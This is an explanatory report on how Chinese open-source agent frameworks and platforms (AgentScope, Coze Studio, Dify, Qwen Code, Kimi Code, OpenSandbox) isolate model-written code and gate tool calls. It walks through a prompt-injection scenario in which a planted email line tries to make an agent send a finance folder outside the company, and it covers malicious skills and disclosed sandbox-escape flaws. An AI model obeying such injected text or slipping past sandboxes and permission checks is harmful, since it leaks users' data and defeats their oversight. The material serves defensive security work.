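# Safety practices in Chinese open-source agent frameworks and platforms

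## What are Chinese agent frameworks and platforms, and why do they need safeguards?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out with tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an app. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next, an agent uses the result of each step to choose another and continues until it finishes the task or something stops it.

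Developers usually start with an agent framework, which is software that connects a model to tools, memory and a control loop. People who would rather not write code can use an agent platform, a service or installable product for assembling and running agents. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot all publish such software as open source, under licences that let others reuse and change the code. Some of them also run hosted versions on their own servers and set the safeguards there. Anyone who hosts a copy themselves is responsible for its safeguards and can leave them off.

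DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) describes two families of Chinese words for agents. One is based on *dàilǐ*, a proxy who acts on somebody's behalf. The other, which includes *zhìnéngtǐ* (an intelligent entity), stresses the system's independence. Agents need safeguards because they combine both traits. They use a person's accounts and files, and they decide for themselves what to do with them.

### One task, step by step

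For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email from a colleague named Lin, find the budget file Lin wants, and send it in reply.

The framework first packages the request for the backbone model, the AI model it calls to decide what to do. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes what this package contains in Alibaba's framework AgentScope: the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, each with a machine-readable description of its purpose and inputs. The model returns a tool call, which is the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Here the call amounts to "open the latest email from Lin". The model cannot open the email itself. The framework does that, so it can check each call before carrying it out.

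That check is the place for a permission, a rule that says which tools, data or accounts an agent may use, and for which actions. AgentScope 2.0 weighs fixed rules, the type of tool and the actual inputs, and then allows the call, refuses it or puts it to the user. Reading mail is something the user has presumably already agreed to, so this call goes through. (Ability came before control here. The developers list shell execution among the additions to version 0.0.4 in AgentScope's *Releases*, while the three-way permission system arrived with 2.0, in May 2026.)

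The email tool returns the text of Lin's message. The framework adds it to the agent's short-term memory, a running record of messages and tool results, and sends the record to the model for the next decision. Gao and colleagues follow a design called ReAct, in which the model reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. A content control, meaning a filter or rule that blocks, changes or labels an agent's inputs or outputs, could inspect the email before the model reads it.

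On the second round, the model generates a request to search the user's folders, perhaps as a shell command. A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions this model-written code can reach when it runs on a real computer. If the sandbox contains only the finance folder, the search can find the budget but not the payroll. AgentScope lets developers choose whether to run the same agent directly on the local file system, in a Docker container (a package that keeps a program partly separate from the rest of the machine) or in a cloud sandbox.

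Sending the reply is the one action here that can't be undone, so it suits an approval step, where the agent stops until a person accepts or refuses the action. AgentScope can signal that confirmation is needed, and the agent waits while the user's screen shows the request. A content control could also check the outgoing message and its attachment. If the user approves, the tool sends the email and reports success, and the model writes a short note confirming that the job is done.

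The errand took four calls to the model, whereas a chatbot would have needed one to answer a question. It also passed through four safeguards, none of which can substitute for another. For example, the sandbox around the file search doesn't prevent an email from going to the wrong address, because the mail tool needs outside access to work.

### Four ways it can go wrong

The most ordinary failure is a mistake by the model. It might attach last year's budget or a draft that lists everyone's salary, or pick the wrong Lin from the address book. Permissions offer little protection because the agent is allowed to send files but has chosen the wrong file or recipient. An approval step helps if the person reads the file name and address before clicking, which they are less likely to do by the fortieth request of the day.

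In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Suppose the email that seems to come from Lin also contains a line asking for the whole finance folder to be sent to another address. The agent loop puts the user's request and the email's contents into one record, and the model has to distinguish the user's instructions from text that looks like instructions. The attack can therefore work even when every program involved runs as its developers intended. A filter may catch the line, and a permission that limits recipients to the company's own addresses would stop the folder from being sent outside the company even if the filter missed it.

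A skill is a package of instructions and code, often by a third party, that gives an agent a new ability. The user in the example might have installed one for handling spreadsheets. If its author is malicious, the instructions can steer the model and the code can run with whatever access the agent has. Skills are also getting easier to install. According to AgentScope's *Release notes* (2026), version 2.0.6, of 7 August, adds a way to browse outside registries of skills and load them into a session. ByteDance's framework DeerFlow lets users add skills written as formatted text without changing the core code. Even previewing a skill can carry some risk. The security fixes listed in NewReleases' *DeerFlow 2.0.0* include a limit on how much a preview may unpack, to defend against archives that expand until they overwhelm the machine.

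The fourth possibility is a flaw in the framework's own code. Before version 2.0.7, released on 24 August 2026, AgentScope opened every scheduled session in a deployment in the same workspace, with the same sandbox, files and installed skills, regardless of which user or agent the session belonged to. If the budget errand had been a monthly scheduled job on a shared server, a stranger's agent could have had access to the file, even if the sandbox kept outsiders out. A month before that release, the developers had fixed a shell tool that classed some file-changing commands as read-only, which could cause errors in any permission that relied on the label.

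Other developers have had to fix similar problems. Kimi's *Changelog* (2026), which covers Moonshot's coding agent Kimi Code, lists several security fixes in version 2.1.0, released on 23 September. One fix closed a gap that let file tools reach outside the working directory. Another stopped a project's stored settings from taking effect before the user had marked the project as trusted. The next day, Moonshot released version 2.1.1, which rolled back some "overly defensive changes" without naming them. Strict safeguards interfere with the work people install an agent to do, and developers quickly hear about it from users.

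### The main software and its makers

Alibaba has the widest range of agent software. AgentScope, first described in a 2024 paper, is its general-purpose framework. Qwen-Agent is a framework for building agents with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen Code is a coding agent that reads, writes and runs code in a developer's project. According to NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.23.2*, a recent version shows permission requests as interactive cards in DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat app. The ecosyste.ms package index entry *@qwen-code/sdk* (2025) lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for the kit that lets other programs control Qwen Code.

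OpenSandbox does a narrower job, supplying sandboxes for other people's agents to run in. Alibaba published it in December 2025, according to the directory entry *OpenSandbox*, and AgentScope has been able to use it since July 2026. Server version 0.1.13 added snapshots, which are saved states that users can restore a sandbox from (NewReleases, *github alibaba/OpenSandbox server/v0.1.13*). The code has since moved from Alibaba's GitHub account to one called opensandbox-group, as the address in NewReleases' *github opensandbox-group/OpenSandbox csharp/sandbox/v0.1.2* shows. The project accepts contributions under Apache 2.0, according to its entry on bestpractices.dev.

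ByteDance's two projects, Coze Studio and DeerFlow, serve different users. Coze Studio is a visual platform where users drag blocks into a workflow, and a self-hosted copy needs only two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, according to *Open Source AI Agent Platform Comparison (2026)*. DEV.co's *coze-studio* dates the latest release to February 2026. VentureBeat's *What is DeerFlow and what should enterprises know* describes DeerFlow as a "SuperAgent harness" that directs several subordinate agents through research and similar work lasting minutes or hours.

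DeerFlow 2.0 shares no code with the 1.x line, so a security test of the old version is a poor guide to the new one. The same is true of Moonshot's coding agent, which has been rebuilt. The first version, kimi-cli, was a Python program under the Apache 2.0 licence (ecosyste.ms, *MoonshotAI/kimi-cli*). Its release 1.46.0 pointed users to the successor, Kimi Code (NewReleases, *github MoonshotAI/kimi-cli 1.46.0*), which is written mainly in TypeScript and uses the MIT licence (ecosyste.ms, *MoonshotAI/kimi-code*). Moonshot put out fourteen releases of Kimi Code between 4 and 26 November 2026, and another on 3 December (Releasebot, *Kimi Code Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Any safety finding about these programs therefore needs to state which version was tested.

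In the table, a dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed. Apache 2.0 and MIT both allow commercial use and modification.

| Software | Maker | Type | Licence | First release | Newest confirmed version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScope | Alibaba | Framework | Apache 2.0 | 2024 | 2.0.7 (August 2026) | AgentScope |
| Qwen-Agent | Alibaba | Framework | – | January 2025 | – | DigiChina |
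| Qwen Code | Alibaba | Coding agent | Apache 2.0 (developer kit) | By December 2025 | 0.23.2 | NewReleases, ecosyste.ms |
| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | Sandbox software | Apache 2.0 | December 2025 | Server 0.1.13 | *OpenSandbox*, NewReleases |
| Coze Studio | ByteDance | Platform | Apache 2.0 | July 2025 | 0.5.1 (February 2026) | DigiChina, DEV.co |
| DeerFlow | ByteDance | Framework | MIT | May 2025 | 2.0.0 | VentureBeat, NewReleases |
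| Youtu-Agent | Tencent | Framework | – | September 2025 | – | DigiChina |
| Open-AutoGLM | Zhipu | Phone agent | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi Code | Moonshot | Coding agent | MIT | May 2026 (kimi-cli: October 2025) | 2.9.0 (December 2026) | ecosyste.ms, Releasebot |
| Dify | LangGenius | Platform | Apache 2.0 with added terms | March 2023 | 1.16.1 (August 2026) | *Open Source AI Agent Platform Comparison (2026)*, Dify |

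Open-AutoGLM, which operates apps on a phone, is a different agent from AutoGLM-Rumination, which Zhipu launched in March 2025. Dify's version number comes from the company's release page, *v3.12.1* (2026), which lists 3.12.1 for the paid enterprise edition and 1.16.1 for the free community edition.

### What counts as Chinese

The simplest test of whether a framework is Chinese is whether the company that maintains its code is based in China. Nine of the ten entries pass. The exception is Dify, which has Chinese founders but is maintained by a US company. Leaving it out would still misrepresent the field, because it is far more popular than most of the others. The platform comparison lists about 111,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) for Dify, while DEV.co lists 21,100 for Coze Studio. Dify's licence is slightly more restrictive than plain Apache 2.0 and may limit selling it as a service.

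Other products are even harder to assign to a country. According to DigiChina, Manus, an agent that drew wide attention in March 2025, came from a Tencent-backed startup in Wuhan, but the firm that released it was based in Singapore.

OpenClaw did more than any of these to make agents popular in China, though it is not Chinese. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a personal project. It went viral in China in early 2026, first among developers, small businesses and enthusiasts. Cloud providers, local governments and the large technology companies followed, according to China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026). Officials also warned about its security.

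OpenClaw runs on the user's machine and calls a model over the internet. The model splits the task into parts, and OpenClaw opens the browser, reads and writes files, and passes the results back to the model. It keeps working in the background while the user is offline, and it takes instructions through chat apps people already have, including WeChat and Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app. AI could already do all of this, and China Briefing attributes OpenClaw's appeal to its packaging, which let people without technical training install it in under an hour with some guidance, whereas they would previously have had to build the connecting software themselves.

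China Briefing points to cheap model calls, hard competition between cloud providers and official support for AI adoption as reasons so many Chinese companies then released their own. The commercial motive is easy to infer from how agents work. An agent may make four or forty model calls to complete a task, so companies sell more model use than they would from a single question. An agent that works through the night needs a computer that stays on, which cloud companies rent out. A hosted version also saves the customer that hour of installation.

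ByteDance's cloud business offers ArkClaw, Tencent offers QClaw, Moonshot offers KimiClaw, MiniMax offers MaxClaw and Zhipu offers AutoClaw. These products combine code that began abroad with a Chinese company's model, servers and default settings. A flaw in the shared code can therefore appear in several of them at once, and each company has to patch its own copy. Alibaba's AgentScope team built its personal assistant, QwenPaw, on its own base instead. AgentScope describes QwenPaw as easy to install on a user's machine or in the cloud, and people can reach it through DingTalk, Feishu or WeChat.

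## How do they isolate the code an agent runs?

When a model writes a script, the framework has to run it on some computer, and the script can do whatever that computer's settings allow. Suppose that in the budget errand, the model looks for Lin's file with a short Python script that also does three things nobody asked for, because of a mistake or a prompt injection. First, it reads a secret from an environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep the key to a paid model service there. The script then opens a private file in the user's home directory and contacts an outside server.

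Contacting the server turns the other two actions into a leak, but data can also get out through what the script prints. That output goes back to the model as a tool result, and the agent can then include it in its next email.

### Kinds of isolation, from weakest to strongest

A separate Python environment, usually called a venv, only gives a project its own set of installed packages, so that two projects on one computer can use different versions of the same library. The script still runs as the same user with the same variables, files and network connection, so all three actions succeed. Some developers add a filter that rejects code using risky modules, but Python has so many ways to reach the same function that a determined attacker can usually find one the filter misses.

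The next step up is system-call filtering. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and each such request is a system call. Linux's seccomp feature limits which calls a process may make. Developers usually combine it with an unprivileged user account and with chroot, which makes one folder look like the whole disk. This hides the home directory from the code, and a filter that excludes network calls stops it from reaching the outside server. Environment variables need separate treatment because they are already in the process's memory when it starts. The filtered code also shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in any permitted call may let it escape.

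WebAssembly is an instruction format for a virtual machine with no direct access to files, the network or the operating system. Pyodide is a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, originally for web browsers. A script in Pyodide can use only what the surrounding program makes available, which may be just a few harmless variables and a simulated disk, with no network connection. The isolation therefore depends largely on that program. A browser already restricts what web pages can do, but on a server the developer has to supply equivalent restrictions. Some Python packages don't work in Pyodide.

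A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, and can cap its use of memory and processor time. The user's home directory is absent unless somebody mounts it, meaning makes it available inside. Most containers can reach the internet unless their operator says otherwise, and they all share the host's kernel. (gVisor, a Google project, reduces that last risk by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the real one.)

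Loose settings can undo much of this isolation. The sample configuration in *code sandbox*, a documentation page for Huawei's EvoFabric framework, caps a container's memory at 4 GB. But it also connects the container directly to the host's network and mounts a host folder that the code can write to. The code can then reach the outside server and any service listening on the host.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel controls a machine that may hold a single script, and needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines, to reach the host. This isolation takes more memory and more administration. A microVM with an open network connection can still send data out, so network access needs separate controls.

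A remote cloud sandbox runs the code on another company's computer, usually in a container or microVM. The user's home directory and secrets aren't on that machine, though developers fairly often copy secrets over so the script can log in to a service. The user also has to trust the provider with any files the task requires.

The ranking is rough because a container on the host's network can expose more than a strict system-call filter, and products often combine several methods. In *Untrusted code*, a guide for customers, Alibaba Cloud warns that a sandbox can't replace input checks, minimal access rights, network controls, resource limits or a review of the output.

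### Coze Studio and Dify

ByteDance published Coze Studio in July 2025 with two ways to run the Python code in a workflow. *两大 AI Agent 平台源码分析* (a source-code analysis of two agent platforms), by a developer who blogs as vvanglro, compared it with Dify that month. Coze Studio's default setting, "local", passed the code directly to Python on the main server. The developers evidently knew this, because a comment in the settings file described the setting as a Python virtual environment (venv) with no isolation, and the line that launched the code included a note to suppress a security scanner's warning about remote code execution.

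The other setting, "sandbox", used Pyodide inside Deno, a program for running JavaScript that blocks access to files, environment variables and the network unless whoever starts it grants permission. The main server started a Python process and sent it the code through a private channel. That process started Deno to run the code, and the result came back through a second channel. Every code step in a workflow therefore started two extra processes, and vvanglro wondered how this would perform under heavy load. The sandbox didn't yet support JavaScript.

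According to the same analysis, ByteDance's hosted service appeared to use the sandbox. If so, the company isolated strangers' code on its own servers more strictly than its published software isolated code by default.

Version 0.5.0 changed that default to the sandbox, according to the vulnerability list in vuln.today's *Coze Studio* (2026). Version 0.5.1 replaced the Pyodide sandbox package with one from LangChain, a US maker of agent software, and removed a script that the developers labelled unsafe (NewReleases). A June 2026 copy of releasealert.dev's *coze-dev/coze-studio* still lists 0.5.1 as the newest release, and vulnerability records from October mention no later one. A new installation should therefore use the sandbox, but an upgrade that keeps the old settings file would presumably keep the "local" setting stored in it.

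Dify has run code separately from its main service since at least July 2025. The main service sends the code over the network to a program called dify-sandbox, which runs in a separate container. For Python, dify-sandbox puts the code in a starter script and saves the script under a random name. Before running the user's code, the script uses chroot to confine the process to one folder, prevents it from gaining new privileges, switches it to an unprivileged user and loads the seccomp filter. One list names the system calls the code may make, and another names calls that can fail without ending the program.

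Dify still used this design in August 2026, when it explained why code steps were failing on some customers' servers. Those customers ran Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines, with strict security settings that remove special privileges from every container. The sandbox needs one of those privileges to call chroot, so it couldn't start. Version 3.12.1 of the enterprise edition lets an operator grant the privilege, which is off by default. Granting it slightly loosens the restrictions on the container so that the sandbox inside can apply its own.

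Dify is more permissive about network access. A copy of its settings that a user posted on Hugging Face in 2025 turns on the sandbox's network and sends web requests through a proxy, an intermediate server that can block requests to internal addresses. The configuration file for dify-sandbox itself, as shown in a July 2025 article on 53AI, also turns on the network, but it has no proxy and includes a comment that leaves the operator to rule out any network risk. Dify's notes for enterprise versions 3.9.5, 3.12.0 and 3.12.1 mention no change to network access for workflow code. The third action in the example would probably still succeed.

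Dify's community version 1.16.0 added a second way to run code through Dify Agent, a type of app with a built-in sandbox for code and shell commands. Dify's *v3.12.0* (2026) also lets paying customers run these agents in Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, with a proxy that restricts outgoing traffic. This is the most restrictive setup Dify offers, and it is off by default. Customers must install extra components before turning it on, or the upgrade fails.

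### AgentScope and OpenSandbox

AgentScope 1.0 included tools that run Python and shell commands. According to a report in VulDB's *AgentScope <= 1.0.18 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, versions up to 1.0.18 saved the model's code to a temporary file and ran it as an ordinary process, with no isolation. Gao and colleagues describe a companion package, AgentScope Runtime, which has an engine for running agents as services and a sandbox for running their tools. A developer who installed only the framework got the code tools without the sandbox.

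A sandbox's safety depends on how long it stays open as well as how well it is isolated. AgentScope can connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. One type of connection opens a new session for each call and closes it afterwards. The other stays open so that, for example, a remote browser keeps its cookies from one page to the next. The agent then does not have to log in repeatedly, but every later step in the session can use the accounts that are already logged in, including a step prompted by a malicious page.

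Version 2.0 brought Runtime's service functions into the main library. It also added the Workspace, a common interface for local files, Docker or a cloud sandbox from E2B, a US company. According to AgentScope, a pool can prepare environments in advance, lend them out and replace any that stop working. Reusing environments saves start-up time, but one user's files must be kept out of the next user's environment. The shared-workspace bug fixed in version 2.0.7 was a failure to keep users separate in this way.

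The documentation for the Java edition goes further and splits an agent into a "Brain" and "Hands". The Brain calls the model, stores the conversation and chooses the next step. The Hands run commands and touch files. Between them passes only a structured request, such as "list the files in this folder", followed by a result. In its guide to building a hosted service this way, AgentScope describes three places for the Hands:

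- In local mode, files and shell commands run on the same machines as the Brain. The guide recommends this for development and trusted internal networks.
- In cloud sandbox mode, the Brain calls a sandbox from Alibaba Cloud or a service compatible with E2B. By default, separate sessions don't share a working folder if the developer has set isolation to the session level.
- In self-hosted mode, a program called a worker runs inside the customer's own network. It regularly asks the Brain for work, carries it out and sends back the result, so the Brain never needs a way into that network.

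The Brain needs the key to the model service, so in cloud or self-hosted mode a script running in the Hands has no reason to hold it. The split between Brain and Hands also lets a security team check separately which text the model receives, which files and addresses the tools can reach, and which results may go back. A worker can mask personal data or shorten a large result before returning it.

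The separation has practical limits. The sample worker handles only shell and file tools so far, and customers who want to connect a database have to do more work themselves. A session can't switch modes partway through, which keeps a single record from mixing actions taken under different levels of protection. If the system restores the conversation after a crash but not the sandbox's files, the agent's record shows a finished job even though the folder is empty.

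OpenSandbox supplies only the Hands. Its Java SDK can attach storage, keep a pool of sandboxes ready and change a sandbox's rules for outgoing traffic, according to NewReleases' *github alibaba/OpenSandbox java/sandbox/v1.0.5*. It also lets developers keep a sandbox until they delete it. This suits long jobs, but a forgotten sandbox may hold files and keys for weeks.

In June 2026, OpenSandbox's *sandboxes/code-interpreter 1.1.0* introduced digital signatures for the container image in which the code runs. Users can check the signatures to confirm that the image came from the project and hasn't been altered since. The signatures don't protect against the script an agent later runs inside the container. That protection still depends on the storage and network settings the developer chose.

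### The same script under each setting

The table shows what should happen to each of the script's three actions, based on the documented designs and settings, not on a test run. A "home file" is a file belonging to the person or server account that runs the software. The AgentScope 2.0 and OpenSandbox rows describe configurations that a developer chooses, because neither has a confirmed single default.

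| Software and version | Read the secret | Open the home file | Contact the outside server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coze Studio before 0.5.0, default "local" | Yes, including model keys | Yes, if the server process can read it | Yes |
| Coze Studio 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, default "sandbox" | No, unless the settings share it | No, unless the settings share it | Only addresses the settings allow |
| Dify 1.16.1, workflow code | No, the main service's keys are in another container | No | Probably, through a proxy (2025 settings) |
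| AgentScope up to 1.0.18, built-in Python tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgentScope 2.0, local | Yes, if a permission rule doesn't stop the call | Same | Same |
| AgentScope 2.0, cloud sandbox | Only if the developer copied it in | No, unless copied in | Depends on the sandbox's network settings |
| OpenSandbox server 0.1.13 | Only if the developer passed it in | Only if its folder is attached | Depends on the rules for outgoing traffic |

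Many Coze Studio users run the main server in a container as well, since ByteDance publishes it as a container image. For them, the old default would have exposed the server's files and keys but not necessarily the owner's personal documents. AgentScope 1.0 put personal documents at greater risk, because developers often run a framework directly on their own laptops, where the home directory holds their personal files.

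The columns for secrets and files vary much more than the network column. Developers are reluctant to cut the connection because agents need to fetch data and install packages. For example, the sample code in RAGFlow's *Code component*, from another Chinese open-source project, fetches a page from GitHub. An open connection is less risky if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing, which is a good reason to keep keys out of it.

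### Disclosed flaws and repairs

Dify's most serious known sandbox flaw affected versions 1.1.0 to 1.1.2. It let code in a workflow escape the JavaScript restrictions and run with full administrator rights, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3466* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws. An attacker could have obtained secret keys, reached internal servers and moved to other systems within dify.ai, the company's hosted service. Version 1.1.3 fixed the flaw.

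OpenCVE gives this flaw a score of 9.8, while OSV's *CVE-2025-3466* (2025) gives 7.2. The scores differ only because the higher one is for an attacker with no account and the lower one is for an attacker who already has extensive rights. The lower score seems more realistic for a private installation, where a person normally needs editing rights to add code to a workflow.

It is harder to establish how long the repair took. The bug-bounty platform huntr, which takes reports of flaws from outside researchers, reserved the CVE number on 9 April 2025 and published the details 89 days later, on 7 July (GCVE, 2025). Dify may have repaired the code at any point before publication. Public dates also don't cover any communication between companies and the Chinese state, to which Chinese rules require companies to report flaws.

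The public timeline is longer for Coze Studio's old default. vvanglro described the missing isolation on 28 July 2025. ByteDance fixed it within seven months in version 0.5.0, which was out by February 2026 because 0.5.1 followed it that month. The developers had added a filter on imported modules by the time of the fix, but attackers could get around it. Before the fix, any registered user could run commands on the server and reach the databases connected to it. The CVE record, with a severity of 8.7, appeared only on 20 October 2026, and vuln.today notes that working attack code is public.

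The same list shows no patch for three other Coze Studio flaws, recorded in September and October 2026, which affect every version up to 0.5.1. Two of them, each scored 8.7, let a user reach other people's workflows or stored data on the same server. The third, scored 7.1, lets a user make the server send requests to internal addresses. All three affect the main server, which is outside the Pyodide sandbox and has far more access than a script does, so none involves escaping the sandbox. They matter most where strangers can register for accounts. ByteDance also hadn't responded to the finder of a minor database flaw (scored 2.1) when its record appeared in April.

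In June 2026, Dify's *v3.9.5* (2026) moved the sandbox to a new base image to remove several known flaws in the underlying software. The new image needs Linux kernel 4.18 or later, and customers with older systems may keep the previous sandbox, which still has those flaws. The release was also meant to fix a flaw that exposed an internal interface of the plugin service, but the fix was incomplete, and Dify issued a corrected image dated 9 June, five days after the release.

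The AgentScope report in VulDB is harder to classify. The tool is meant to run Python, and its developers could reasonably say that Runtime was meant to provide isolation. But the tool's input comes from a model that may have just processed a stranger's email, and the tool's name gives a developer no reason to expect that isolation requires a second package. Version 2.0 makes isolation easier to choose, but its local mode still runs code on the host, so it improves the design more than it fixes the reported behaviour.

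Software from outside China has had these problems too. n8n, a German workflow automation tool, also ran Python in Pyodide. From version 1.0.0 until a fix in 2.0.0, users who could edit workflows were able to break out of Pyodide and run commands on the host with n8n's own privileges, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail*. This is the closest available precedent for the risk in Coze Studio's current default, though Deno adds a further barrier around Pyodide there, provided that the operator doesn't grant it broad permissions.

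NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* describes another, later escape from n8n's Python restrictions, whose impact depended on where the code ran. In "internal" mode, an attacker could take control of the whole n8n installation. In "external" mode, the code ran in a neighbouring container, so the attacker got control of only that container. The developers had assumed that the filter might fail. Dify's layout also limits the damage this way, while Coze Studio launches its sandbox from within the main service.

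### Convenient defaults or safe ones?

Platforms have some good reasons to run code without isolation by default. People trying out an agent platform want it to work within minutes, and a sandbox adds more ways for it to fail. Coze Studio's sandbox needs Deno and a package that it downloads at runtime, so it may not start on a server without open internet access. It also adds two processes to every code step and doesn't support every Python library. Dify's sandbox fails on some strictly configured servers. A developer testing their own ten-line script on a spare machine gains little from a sandbox, and the Coze Studio settings file clearly stated what "local" meant.

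That argument works best when the person who installs the software also writes the code. With an agent, the model writes it, often after reading outside material. Alibaba Cloud's guide rates AI-generated code as a medium risk even when it has limited access and handles only masked data (data with identifying details hidden). The rating rises to high if the code installs third-party packages, uses the public internet or processes live business data. Many ordinary agent tasks do at least one of these. The guide also advises against giving such code powerful cloud credentials by default, but under Coze Studio's old setting, every script could access the server's keys.

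Software installed as a trial also tends to stay in use, and it can move from one person's laptop to a shared server with its original settings. The old Coze Studio default was tolerable for a single user on a laptop but dangerous on a shared server, and the installation didn't require anyone to reconsider it.

Some Chinese projects leave code execution off until a sandbox is available. RAGFlow requires users to enable its sandbox in the settings and restart the service. If they haven't installed gVisor properly, the code step times out but doesn't expose the server. FastGPT, another Chinese platform for building agents, leaves the address of its sandbox service blank, so people who host it themselves have to set one up before code steps will work. FastGPT's *Workflow nodes* says that code in the sandbox can't reach the host's files or internal network, and that each run is limited to 60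 seconds by default. FastGPT's *Deployment and upgrades* recommends that operators also restrict which outside modules the code can load.

Smaller changes to defaults can cause users almost no inconvenience. QwenPaw, Alibaba's personal assistant, used to accept connections from other machines when it ran in Docker with the suggested settings. An early release, NewReleases' *github agentscope-ai/QwenPaw v0.0.5*, limited connections to the user's own machine by default. Users can still change the setting to allow access from elsewhere.

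The case is stronger for safe defaults with a clearly labelled way to turn them off. Developers who need an unsupported library can change the setting in a minute, and they will know they have done so. If the default is unsafe, the people who most need protection have to discover that it's missing, as Coze Studio's users had to do from a comment in a settings file. ByteDance reversed that default in version 0.5.0, which suggests it came to a similar view. Dify and AgentScope still leave customers to select the strongest isolation. Dify starts with a sandbox, but a developer who picks AgentScope's local mode has only its permission rules to protect the host from the model's code.

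## Who decides what an agent may do?

Permission rules matter even inside a sandbox, which can't stop the agent from emailing the wrong Lin.

### From a proposed call to a decision

Before running a tool call, the framework checks it against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, usually gives a pattern for the inputs, and specifies whether the framework allows a matching call, refuses it or asks a person. If two rules match, the stricter one normally applies. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode, a general setting for how much the agent may do without asking. When the framework refuses a call, the model gets a message saying so and can try something else.

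Good rules follow the principle of least privilege. *智能体安全实践报告*, a 2025 report on agent security by the Chinese company 360's vulnerability research institute (360漏洞研究院) and Tsinghua University, defines this as granting only the specific permissions that a task requires. For the budget errand, the agent would need permission only to read Lin's email, open the finance folder and send mail to company addresses. An allowlist applies this principle by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. A denylist blocks only the actions on it, so its writer has to think of every harmful action in advance.

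Temporary credentials add a time limit. These keys or login tokens expire after an hour, say, or when the task ends, so a stolen copy soon stops working. Many companies don't yet give each agent separate credentials, let alone temporary ones. Tencent Cloud's *Enterprise Agent Security Governance* cites a July 2026 VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, in which only 32% gave each agent its own controlled identity and 69% had some agents sharing credentials. If one of those agents leaks a shared key, the company can't cancel it without cutting off the others, and the logs won't show which agent used it.

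A developer can also tell the model what to avoid, for instance by writing "never delete files" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a session. The model usually complies, but it may misjudge a case, or a prompt injection may cause it to disobey. A rule in the framework's code applies whatever the model generates. Anthropic, the US company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in its documentation that prompts shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

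Rules in code match the wording of a command, not its effect, so a rule that blocks one delete command won't stop a script from removing the same files another way.

### AgentScope's order of checks

The release announcement for AgentScope 2.0 presents its permission system under the heading "bounded autonomy". Suppose the agent wants to delete last year's budget with a shell command. In the recommended default mode, AgentScope's *Permission Mode*, which describes version 2.0.5, gives this order:

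1. If a deny rule matches, the framework refuses the call.
2. If an ask rule matches, the user decides.
3. If the call only reads, the framework allows it.
4. Otherwise, the tool examines the actual inputs. It can allow the call, refuse it, or raise a safety warning that goes to the user even if an allow rule matches.
5. If an allow rule matches, the framework allows the call.
6. If nothing has settled the question, the user decides.

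According to AgentScope's *Permission System*, which describes version 2.0.2, the safety warnings cover files such as login keys, cloud credentials and shell startup scripts. An old budget is not one of these files, and no rule covers deletion, so the call reaches the last step and the user sees a prompt.

That prompt also offers to save a rule for next time. AgentScope describes the saved rule as covering identical calls, but its shell command rules match the beginning of a command, so a rule can cover much more than the command shown. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy works similarly. If the user picks "Yes, don't ask again", it saves the most stable opening part of the command as an allow rule, according to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*.

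The third step has become more permissive. In version 2.0.2, the tools for reading and searching files needed an allow rule or a prompt in default mode, but in 2.0.5 they pass automatically. This spares users many prompts, but reading can still be harmful, because whatever the agent reads goes to the model. In the order above, the read-only test comes before the safety warnings, so a command that displays a credentials file may pass without a prompt unless the test makes an exception for such files. An operator can prevent this with a deny rule. Because of the same order, the bug fixed in July 2026, which labelled some file-changing commands as read-only, could have let those commands skip the safety warnings and run without a prompt.

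The other four modes change what happens to calls that would otherwise need a prompt:

- "Explore" refuses anything that makes a change.
- "Accept edits" allows changes to files inside chosen folders and asks about most other changes.
- "Don't ask" is for scheduled jobs. It allows the same edits but refuses every call that would have needed a person.
- "Bypass" allows everything that no rule or tool forbids. It skips the safety warnings, including those for commands that would erase the whole disk. Deny rules, ask rules and outright refusals by a tool still apply.

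AgentScope recommends bypass only for sandboxes and fully trusted runs. Bypass turns the permission system into a denylist, so the documentation tells developers to add deny rules for whatever they want to protect.

None of this covers Lin's email automatically. The detailed checks belong to AgentScope's own shell and file tools, and a company that adds a mail tool has to write checks for it. Under the standard matching method, a rule that specifies inputs applies only to calls with exactly those inputs, which is useless for email, while a blanket rule lets every message through. A developer who wants to allow any address inside the company has to program that check. AgentScope gives the example of a deployment tool that always asks before it acts on a live system, even if someone has given it blanket permission on test systems.

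### Qwen Code and Kimi Code

Qwen Code's *Approval Mode*, from version 0.17.0 of May 2026, lists five modes for Alibaba's coding agent. In Plan mode, the agent only reads. In the default mode, it asks before every file change and shell command. In Auto-Edit mode, it changes files without asking but still asks about commands. The most permissive mode, YOLO (for "you only live once"), approves every call, and commands run with all the rights of the user's terminal. The guide advises anyone using YOLO to back up important files first.

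Auto mode comes between Auto-Edit and YOLO and uses an AI model to make some of the decisions. As Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* explains, fixed rules come first. Deny rules block a call, ask rules prompt the user, and narrow allow rules let the call through. Simple reads and edits inside the project folder then pass without further review. A separate model call, the classifier, judges the rest. It gives a verdict in about 300 milliseconds, and if the verdict is "block", a second review of three to five seconds can overturn it. If the classifier is unavailable, Qwen Code blocks the call. After three blocks or two failures in a row, the next call goes to the user.

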